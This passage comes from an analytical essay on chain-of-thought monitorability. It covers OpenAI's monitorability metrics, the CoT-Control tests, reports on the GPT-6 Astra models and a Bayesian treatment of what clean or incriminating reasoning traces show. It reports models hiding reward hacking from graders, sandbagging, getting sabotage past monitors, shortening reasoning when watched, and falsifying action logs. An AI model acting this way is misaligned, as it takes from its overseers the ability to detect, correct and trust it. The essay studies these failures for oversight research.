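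Suppose another model cheats in only 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor flags the same shares of cheating and honest attempts as before. That means it flags 16 of the cheating attempts and 49 of the honest ones. The share of its flags that are correct falls from 64% to 25%, but g-mean² is still 0.76. The researchers wanted a score that does not change with the cheating rate, because models cheat at different rates and this should not affect a comparison of their monitorability.

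The score depends on both the model and the monitor. If a trace is in French and the monitor cannot read French, the score will be low even if the trace contains everything the monitor needs. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor unless they say otherwise.

Process tests count only the true positive rate, because a model can follow a valid route and still slip and get the answer wrong. Intervention tests can overstate how much a monitor detects. Suppose a question has four options and a hint that points to one of them. Without the hint, the model picks that option 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the option 85% of the time. The hint is responsible for 80 ÷ 85, or 94%, of those choices. But the researchers see only the rise from 25% to 85%, which guarantees a share of at least 60 ÷ 85, or 71%. They therefore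 give full marks for detection to a monitor that flags 71% of the choices, even though it may have missed a quarter of the cases where the hint mattered. To reduce this problem, they recommend questions where a model is unlikely to pick the hinted answer by chance.

### What OpenAI found

Monitors generally did best when they could read everything the model wrote, but the results varied a lot between tasks. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples, which asks whether the person in a real-life anecdote was in the wrong and tests whether the model leans towards the user's view. On tasks where all the model's tools failed, the model could lie about finishing the work with almost no reasoning, and the researchers found traces that gave no sign of the lie.

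The researchers also tracked monitorability in two frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, during reinforcement learning (RL). Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes largely matched changes in the length of the traces. *Monitoring Monitorability* concludes that RL did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at this scale, but cautions that two runs are little evidence.

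During o3's training, monitorability fell on three intervention tests, though the average did not show this. Two of the tests used multiple-choice questions with hints, drawn from GPQA and DAFT. The third gave the model a reason to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The researchers think scores on the hinted questions fell because o3 wrote less reasoning on them. On the sandbagging test, o3 had almost stopped responding to the reason for failing, so its score mostly reflected noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a new way to filter out such noisy questions. Shorter reasoning and a flaw in the metric could therefore explain the three lower scores, though an outsider who saw only those scores might have suspected a grader that penalised candour.

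The same paper says that OpenAI does not apply direct pressure to the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that other parts of training could still lead to obfuscation. One is deliberative alignment, a safety-training method. It includes a single round in which the developer selects some of the model's attempts, partly by the content of their reasoning, and trains the model on them. No one could tell from a finished model's score whether its developer had used this method.

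Monitorability also depends on how a company runs a model. OpenAI trained models of different sizes, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and gave them all RL on the same tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes, and the slight loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". It trained each size only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. But even a single model with fixed weights tended to be more monitorable when it reasoned for longer. Two evaluators who tested the same model at different settings could therefore get different scores, even though its training was the same.

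Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. OpenAI tested three outside models whose full reasoning was available, using only the tasks that did not require tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest monitorability, which fits Anthropic's later admission that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information. But a small Qwen model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek's R1 had about the same trade-off between monitorability and trace length as o3, even though R1's own training had included a grader that read the reasoning. The monitors were also all OpenAI models, and may have been better at reading traces from other OpenAI models.

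An evaluator can sometimes get more evidence by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI's researchers asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while the earlier reasoning was still in the model's context. This improved the monitor's performance, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly. Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about these questions. Its answers alone helped less, so the method would be less useful to outsiders who cannot see raw reasoning.

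### A test for damage that the researchers had caused

To find out whether the tests could detect harmful training, OpenAI's researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini using otherwise standard RL on a broad range of tasks. In one run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. The model's monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because its traces became much shorter. Monitorability kept falling after the length stabilised, and some traces contained only filler words such as "Weasel".

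In another run, the researchers penalised the model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability declined slightly on the impossible coding tasks, where reward hacking was the behaviour to be detected, but they saw no general decline. They suspect the effect was small because the topics rarely came up in training.

*Monitoring Monitorability* describes this as somewhat reassuring, since narrow pressure may not make a model secretive about everything. But the suite caught the change because one of its 13 evaluations covered the penalized topic. If none had covered it, the scores might not have moved. An average would have been even less sensitive, since a drop of 0.20 in one of 13 evaluations lowers the average by only 0.015. This is also a reason to be cautious about the steady overall score that OpenAI reported for its accidentally graded models.

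### CoT-Control

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities published CoT-Control, the set of tests behind the controllability scores. One task is to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models struggle with such tasks. A model that cannot change its reasoning when told to will probably also struggle to disguise it from a monitor.

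The researchers tested 13 models. Press accounts differ on the highest score: The Decoder gives 36.1%, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives about 15.4%. Both say the models generally had weak control over their reasoning. Models did far better when similar instructions applied to their final answers, obeying them 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake in its reasoning and then used it four more times.

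Larger open-weight models had more control over their chains of thought. Longer traces, harder tasks, and RL on tasks with checkable answers all reduced that control. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points. Prompts found by automatic search improved control, but the gains barely carried over to new kinds of instruction.

A low score is good evidence that a model cannot edit its reasoning on request, but weaker evidence about what training has already taught it to omit. The coding agent in the earlier example learned to cheat without mentioning it. That agent needs no instruction to leave the cheating out of its reasoning, and it might still be unable to avoid the word "chromosome" when told to. A high score is equally ambiguous, because a model can have an ability that it seldom uses against a monitor.

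### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, the reassuring result no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these scores from OpenAI's tests, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | CoT controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The comparison uses traces of similar length, which matters because longer traces are harder to control and Astra often writes shorter ones. For the same reason, these figures cannot be compared with the 0.3% reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which came from traces of 10,000 characters.

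OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in a code. The Stack quotes the card as saying that Astra wrote "empty or nearly empty CoTs more often". In March, telling models about a monitor had made little difference to their control over their chains of thought, but Astra sometimes wrote much less when told about one.

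OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but a monitor can also raise fewer flags because it has less information. OpenAI's other alignment tests are stronger evidence of better behaviour where they measure what the model did without relying on its reasoning.

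The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, according to a passage quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed a larger share of violations when it read both the full reasoning and the actions than when it read only the actions. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified, or models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

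Models may also write differently when they think someone is testing them. Exame reports a November study in which OpenAI looked for signs in six models' reasoning that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, they appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. A model's score on a test it recognises may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

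### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes Astra's loss of monitorability to the model's increased intelligence. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the loss a by-product of that increase and not of "architecture changes". The system card links the loss to Astra's no-CoT capability, which is what the model can do without writing any reasoning. OpenAI has also denied that direct pressure on the CoT caused the loss.

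Critics focused on Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra used recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, and that this had alarmed safety experts. A looped model sends information through some of its layers several times for each token. If a model had 100 layers and ran 40 of them four times, information would pass through 60 + 160 = 220 layers for each token. The model could then carry out more steps that depend on earlier ones without writing anything down, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text.

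The two explanations can both be true. If looping helps a model solve harder problems silently, the architecture is part of what made it more intelligent. To show that looping didn't matter, OpenAI would have to compare models with and without it that were otherwise equally capable. Comparing Astra with Sol cannot show this, because the two may differ in many other ways.

Greater intelligence also explains only why Astra can leave its reasoning out, not why it does, since a model could still write down steps it no longer needs to. According to Gizmodo, the system card says that Astra can respond to the presence of a monitor by shortening its CoT disproportionately. Something in its training must have made that response likely, even if OpenAI never intended it.

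A more intelligent model may also be more sensitive to the same training pressure. By the earlier formula, training favours leaving reasoning unwritten when the penalty for writing it out is larger than the resulting gain in pass rate. Suppose that a length penalty, or some other part of training, in effect lowers the reward for writing out reasoning by 0.02. If a model passes 90% of tasks with written reasoning and 60% without it, the gain is 0.30, so training favours writing. If a stronger model passes 95% with it and 94% without it, the gain is 0.01, so training with the same penalty favours leaving the reasoning unwritten. Monitorability could therefore fall sharply between two models even if the developer truthfully reports that it trained both in the same way.

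Some critics suspect the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. Haskins and colleagues found evidence that models can learn from documents about monitors to obfuscate. This makes the suspicion plausible, but it is not evidence about Astra in particular.

There was also disagreement inside OpenAI. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, including Korbak, had been concerned that the company might be giving its models a new ability to hide their thinking. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Korbak's earlier statement is consistent with that concern, since a design can threaten future monitoring without having caused the decline in Astra.

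### The lifecycle study

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers looked at two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, instead of using g-mean² as their main measure.

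They found that better pretraining improved no-CoT capability. Their measure of pretraining was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct token)

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/32, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it had given every correct token a probability of 1/8. The link may exist because some tokens are hard to predict without working something out. For example, to predict the last line of a calculation when the text skips the steps, a model has to do those steps internally.

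Some changes to the architecture also improved no-CoT capability. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's September statement that architecture had not caused the shift in Astra. It may still be correct, because Astra's particular changes might have had little effect, or their effect on no-CoT capability might not have carried over to monitorability. But evaluators can no longer rule out architecture as a cause in general.

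RL and model-generated data could both increase the other proxy, CoT controllability. For RL, this is the opposite of the March result, in which training on tasks with checkable answers had reduced controllability. Both results can be true if the effect depends on the tasks, the rewards or the starting model. Either way, an outsider cannot infer from a model's controllability score how much RL it has had.

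Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent. According to Inc. Russia, the study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. No-CoT capability is limited as a proxy in a similar way, because a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out.

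In an independent essay, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) makes the case about pretraining more forcefully, arguing that lower perplexity consistently goes with greater no-CoT capability and that changes such as looping can increase that capability further. draganover asks every frontier developer to publish how perplexity and no-CoT capability relate in its own models, as OpenAI has done.

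OpenAI's published perplexities show when its pretraining improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then rapid gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. That pattern roughly fits a recent decline in monitorability, but perplexities are hard to compare because they also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and which text it tests on. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. It may also have changed its RL, training data and architecture over the same period, so a correlation across its models cannot show how much pretraining contributed to the decline.

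### What would separate the causes

Different kinds of training can make a model less monitorable. Of the three damaged models that Anwar and colleagues retrained, one had become less monitorable through a length penalty, one through pressure from a monitor and one through synthetic documents. A low monitorability score on a finished model is a good reason to rely less on its reasoning, whatever the cause. To find the cause, an evaluator needs to compare the model with other versions of it.

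| Suspected cause | Useful comparison | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | No-CoT capability of several base models, before any RL | Base models and their perplexities |
| Recurrent depth | Two models trained alike, one with looping and one without | Retraining, probably at a small scale |
| RL on answers | Monitorability at regular intervals during RL, with trace length recorded | Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training |
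| A grader that read the reasoning | The same stage of RL with the reasoning hidden from the grader | Retraining and the grading code |
| Imitated reasoning | The model before and after fine-tuning, and the same fine-tuning with other traces | Checkpoints, the training data and retraining |

Comparing checkpoints can show when a change happened. If monitorability is high at the start of RL and low at the end, something during RL probably triggered the decline, though better pretraining may have made it possible. The rewards, the tasks and the length of the traces may all have changed together, so checkpoints cannot show which part of RL was responsible. The developer can separate these effects by retraining the model and changing one thing at a time.

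*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google estimated the effect of training on the chain of thought by analysing a small training run that was not part of any released model. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which let Google attribute the decline in the first run to direct pressure on the reasoning.

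An evaluator who tested only the final model would have found that 36.4% of its hacks were silent, but could not have known how many were silent before. Some hacks were silent from the start, so even a confirmed silent hack does not prove that a grader taught the model to hide it. Google's experiment also shows that a small retraining run can be useful, although it cannot show how strong the effect would be in a frontier model.

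A developer that keeps old checkpoints can also run new tests on them and find out when an ability appeared. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because CoT-Control did not yet exist.

Developers already have some of the necessary data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. OpenAI has published a series of these evaluations for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. A similar series for Astra, starting with the base model, would show whether its monitorability declined gradually or at a particular stage.

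Current proposals for disclosure mostly concern the finished model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give third parties access to the chain of thought and to publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), a code of practice already calls for reports on monitorability to be filed with the EU's AI Office. But a developer could publish all four indicators without explaining why they had changed. Reporting them for the base model and a few checkpoints as well would make them much more useful as evidence about training.

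With open-weight models, outsiders can make some of these comparisons themselves. DeepSeek has released R1, its base model and the experimental R1-Zero. R1-Zero was trained with no reward for the content of its reasoning, so a researcher could give all three models the same tests and look for differences. A difference between R1-Zero and R1 could still have several causes, because R1's training also included fine-tuning on selected traces, a language bonus and a safety reward model. Separating these causes would require having the intermediate checkpoints or repeating the training.

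## How much a trace can show when its training history is uncertain

An evaluator who cannot find out how a developer trained a model's reasoning can still estimate how much a trace should change their mind about whether the model is aligned. The estimate depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely an aligned model and a misaligned one would be to produce the trace. "Misaligned" here means the model would cheat or deceive when it had something to gain.

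odds of alignment after reading the trace = odds before × P(trace | aligned) ÷ P(trace | misaligned)

### One clean trace

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in one of its traces. An aligned model's traces look clean to the monitor 98% of the time. A misaligned model's traces look clean 20% of the time if its reasoning is still candid, and 90% if training has taught it to leave misbehaviour out. "Pressure" means any such training, whether through a grader, imitated reasoning or spillover.

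If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance of pressure, the calculation is:

P(clean | misaligned) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

P(misaligned | clean) = (0.1 × 0.41) ÷ (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4%

| Chance of pressure | Likelihood ratio in favour of alignment | Chance of misalignment after a clean trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 2.4 to 1 | 4.4% |
| 100% | 1.1 to 1 | 9.3% |

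If pressure is certain, the evaluator learns almost nothing from the clean trace.

Uncertainty about pressure also limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose the trace of a misaligned model without pressure always revealed its misalignment, so that the 20% fell to zero. With a 30% chance of pressure, the ratio would still be only 0.98 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9), or about 3.6 to 1, and the chance of misalignment after a clean trace would still be 3%. For a clean trace to favour alignment by 20 to 1, the chance of pressure would have to be below about 5%. The evaluator could reach that ratio by learning more about the training, or by finding a monitor that also catches misaligned models under pressure, for instance by reading their actions.

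Korbak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They wrote that on tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but does not by itself provide strong evidence of safety.

### Linked causes and shared histories

The calculation assumes that pressure is equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned, but one kind of training could cause both. METR described how this might have happened with Claude Opus 4. Reinforcement learning may have given the model an incentive to ignore instructions when it saw a chance to hack a reward. Because Anthropic trained against the hacks it caught, the model may also have had an incentive to be careful about revealing them. METR thought the model's limited capabilities were strong evidence against this, but also thought Anthropic should take the concern more seriously.

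The calculation depends on the chance of pressure given that the model is misaligned. If that chance is 60% while the overall chance of pressure is still 30%, a clean trace leaves a 6.6% chance of misalignment instead of 4.4%, and the ceiling falls to 1.8 to 1. Pressure could also make misalignment rarer. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, the agent trained against a monitor cheated less overall. If only 15% of misaligned models had been under pressure, the chance of misalignment after a clean trace would be 3.3%.

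Reading more of a model's traces provides limited extra evidence, because they all share one training history. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same problem in police identity parades. They assumed that in a fair parade, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, while in a badly run parade, a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are badly run and the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Beyond a certain number, each further witness who agrees makes it more likely that the parade was badly run.

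The table shows the chance that the model is misaligned after a run of clean traces, given an initial 10% chance of misalignment and a 30% chance of pressure. The first column of results is wrongly calculated as if each trace came from a separate training history. In the second, the model has one history, and 10% of a misaligned model's traces are still not clean under pressure. In the third, 99.5% of traces are clean under pressure, whether or not the model is aligned.

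| Clean traces in a row | Separate histories | One history, occasional slips | One history, almost no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.0007% | 6.9% |

In the last column, the chance of misalignment starts to rise again after about four traces. An aligned model without pressure would produce about two false alarms in 100 traces, so a set with none suggests pressure, and a clean trace from a model under pressure is not evidence for or against misalignment. With more clean traces, the chance would return to 10%. If 60% of misaligned models had been under pressure, as in the earlier variation, the chance would approach 20%, which is higher than before the evaluator read any traces. METR used similar reasoning when it said that a much better-behaved successor to GPT-5.6 Sol could worry it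 more.

A large set of clean traces is strong evidence that a model behaves well only if a model that had learned to hide misbehaviour would still sometimes reveal it in its reasoning. Sampling many kinds of task makes this more likely, because a faulty grader may have had access to the reasoning on only a few of them. During Claude Mythos Preview's training, one such fault affected three kinds of environment.

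### Incriminating traces

Doubts about training weaken the evidence from an incriminating trace much less. With the same numbers, 2% of an aligned model's traces look incriminating, compared with 80% of a misaligned model's without pressure and 10% with it. After one such trace, the chance of misalignment is 82% if the evaluator has ruled out pressure and 77% if there is a 30% chance of it. The difference is small because aligned models rarely write incriminating traces, even though pressure makes them rarer in misaligned models too.

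If pressure is certain, the figure falls to 36%, assuming that pressure reduced real admissions but not false alarms. A grader that penalises suspicious sentences would probably reduce both. If it made both eight times rarer, the figure would return to 82%.

An incriminating trace is also evidence about the training. In the example, it lowers the chance that training put pressure on the reasoning from 30% to 11%, because models under that pressure seldom write such traces. A clean trace raises the chance only to 32%.

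An incriminating trace is weaker evidence of misalignment if it could have an innocent explanation. If 10% of an aligned model's traces looked incriminating instead of 2%, the chance of misalignment after one such trace would fall from 77% to 40%. The chance after a clean trace would rise only from 4.4% to 4.8%. An evaluator with an incriminating trace should therefore spend time checking for a false alarm, while one with a clean trace should spend it investigating the model's history. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful for flagging suspicious actions if having the model try again takes few resources.

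A model that has read many stories and papers about scheming AI may repeat their phrases without any plan behind them, which can cause false alarms. Role-play can also cause them, because some tests give the model a goal, push it hard to pursue that goal and make deception the easiest way to do so. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment in its assessment of four companies in early 2026. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

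Reasoning about tests is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the scenario itself. They examined part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of traces that identified the situation as such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning could not explain the increase, which also occurred where traces stayed about the same length.

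Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming, such as considering how a grader might catch a lie, alongside both good and bad behaviour, so a trace may look incriminating even when the model behaves well. In one test, the model answered a survey that would decide what it could do in a later deployment, and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training, it reasoned more and more about oversight and rewards, yet it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. Its reasons for misbehaving could not be read directly from the traces. Some words also changed meaning during training, and the model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the scenario. A monitor that took such words literally could misread the trace in either direction.

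Another of their tests, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, shows how hard it is to interpret reasoning that disappears. Between the end of the training they studied and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or was still thinking about the grader without writing it down. Its actions show that the falsification nearly stopped, but they can't show whether it would behave as well when it believed nobody was checking.

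When a model mentions a test and then behaves well, the remark may not explain the behaviour. Apollo Research found a correlation of this kind in GPT-5, but says in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it no longer considers this clear evidence that the model avoided deception because it knew it was in a test.

### Unfaithful but informative

In August 2025, METR argued that a trace can be highly informative even if it is unfaithful. Its evidence was the study with clues, in which a model that needed written reasoning to use a clue almost always revealed in its trace that it had used it.

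How much a trace shows depends on how much work the model has to do. A remark that a professor favours answer A can sway a model without any intermediate steps, so the remark may never appear in the trace. If the model has to decode a clue, the decoding appears in the trace, even without an acknowledgement that there was a clue.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticises tests that count a trace as faithful only if it mentions the hint that changed the answer. According to the paper, a missing hint is not enough to call a trace unfaithful, because such tests assume that a model's internal computation can be cleanly written out as a step-by-step explanation.

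Sceptics can reply that a dangerous goal is more like the professor's remark than the coded clue. METR's review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4 supports them. Anthropic had argued that a model hiding its motives would have to devise a strategy for doing so without writing any reasoning. METR answered that the model might not need a strategy, because keeping quiet could be intuitive as well as learned. Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It might also have learned to recognise a test without reasoning about it. METR considered such hidden reasoning unlikely.

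Both arguments can be right, because one is about plans and the other is about motives. Traces are better evidence that a model is not carrying out a complicated plan than that it has no bad goals. An evaluator can therefore give more weight to tasks where misbehaviour would require written reasoning. Suppose that on such a task, a misaligned model under pressure could keep its trace clean only 40% of the time instead of 90%. A clean trace would then leave a 4.3% chance of misalignment, even if pressure were certain. That is about the same chance as a clean trace leaves on an ordinary task when the probability of pressure is 30%. The evaluator should first check that the model can't misbehave without the reasoning.

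### Checking traces against actions

Sometimes an evaluator can measure, rather than guess, how often a model hides misbehaviour. This requires a set of cases where something other than the trace, such as a hidden test, shows that the model cheated. Suppose the traces leave out the cheating in seven of ten such cases. Under the example's assumptions, that result is about 73 times more likely with pressure than without it, so the chance of pressure rises from 30% to 97%. If the traces had left out the cheating in only two cases, pressure would be almost impossible.

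The measurement is useful whatever caused the model to leave misbehaviour out of its chain of thought. But a model that writes freely about skipping tests may still leave out something else, so the result applies mainly to the kind of misbehaviour in the sample.

Trends over time are harder to use. Anthropic observed that the reward hacks it caught in Opus 4's code and the mentions of hacking it caught in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate during training. It argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacking. METR replied that it wasn't obvious what rates to expect from such a model. Both counts also leave out any hacks or mentions that Anthropic missed.

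The record of actions must also be reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, with raw reasoning, from agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents often wrote explicitly about trying to fool an automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had falsified part of the record of what they did. METR found only small-scale falsification but could not rule out having missed more.

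In this case the agents were more candid in their reasoning than in the action log. They seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning. METR was not sure why, but suggested that OpenAI's attempts to avoid training on the chain of thought might be one reason. An evaluator comparing traces with actions therefore needs an action log that the agent cannot alter.

### Questions for the developer, and a range for the reader

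General assurances leave gaps, so an evaluator should ask about specific ways training could have shaped the reasoning. In a 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the chain of thought came only from pretraining and rewards for outcomes, and that nobody had summarised or altered it. METR also asked whether training had directly optimised the reasoning to be legible or to win people's approval, and whether the model did an unusual amount of computation between visible tokens. It asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

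If a model has misbehaved, investigators can ask narrower questions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

The evaluator can publish a conclusion for each plausible training history rather than a single figure, and can also work out where the decision would change. Suppose a company will use a model for sensitive work only if the chance of misalignment is below 5%. In the example, one clean trace is enough if the chance that training put pressure on the reasoning is below about 38%. People who disagree about whether that chance is 10% or 30% can then agree on the decision, and those who think it is 60% know what evidence to ask for.

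### Three cases

The table applies the same numbers to three cases. The 10% starting point is again only an illustration, not an estimate for these models.

| Case | Chance of pressure | Misaligned, after one clean trace | Misaligned, after one incriminating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with an assurance and a search for faults | 20% | 3.7% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a known small exposure | 18% to 40% | 3.5% to 5.2% | 79% to 74% |
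| A model whose developer discloses nothing | 30% to 100% | 4.4% to 9.3% | 77% to 36% |

Of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 comes closest to having a checked assurance. OpenAI gave METR an assurance about it in 2025, and did not list it among the affected models after searching past training runs. Suppose half of the original 30% chance of pressure came from possible grader faults and half from imitation and spillover. If the search covered GPT-5 and would have found 80% of grader faults, the chance of pressure falls to about 20%. If a check would also have found 80% of the other causes, the chance would fall to 8%, and a clean trace would then leave a 2.8% chance of misalignment. The assurance alone would have ruled out much less.

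GPT-5.4 Thinking's exposure is certain, but we don't know whether it taught the model to leave anything out. Redwood Research tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the model had stopped mentioning power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Adding 15% for imitation and spillover gives the table's lower figure of 18%.

However, a model can only stop mentioning such goals if it has them. If there is a 10% chance that it has them, a 3% chance overall means a 30% chance if it does, which gives the higher figure of 40%. Redwood did not estimate how likely the model was to have such goals, so this conversion shows only how much the interpretation matters. The lower figure is about as good as GPT-5's, because a small exposure that a company has found and studied can be less worrying than one that nobody has looked for.

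The chance of training pressure that an evaluator assumes could also depend on the purpose of the monitoring. Redwood expected attempts to do damage to remain visible even if mentions of goals had disappeared. An evaluator could therefore assume a low chance of pressure when deciding whether a monitor would stop harmful actions, and a higher one when deciding whether the model has bad goals.

When a developer discloses nothing, the evaluator has little basis for estimating the chance that the reasoning was graded in training. As far as outside researchers could tell, xAI had disclosed nothing as of autumn 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI both found accidental grading when they looked, so 30% is a reasonable minimum, and the table gives a range up to 100%. At 50%, a clean trace would leave a 5.9% chance of misalignment.

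If the developer also shows only summaries of the reasoning, clean text is even weaker evidence. Suppose the summariser drops half of all incriminating passages, whether real admissions or false alarms. With a 50% chance of pressure, a clean summary would leave an 8% chance of misalignment, only slightly below the original 10%. An incriminating summary would still raise it to 71%, the same as an incriminating raw trace.
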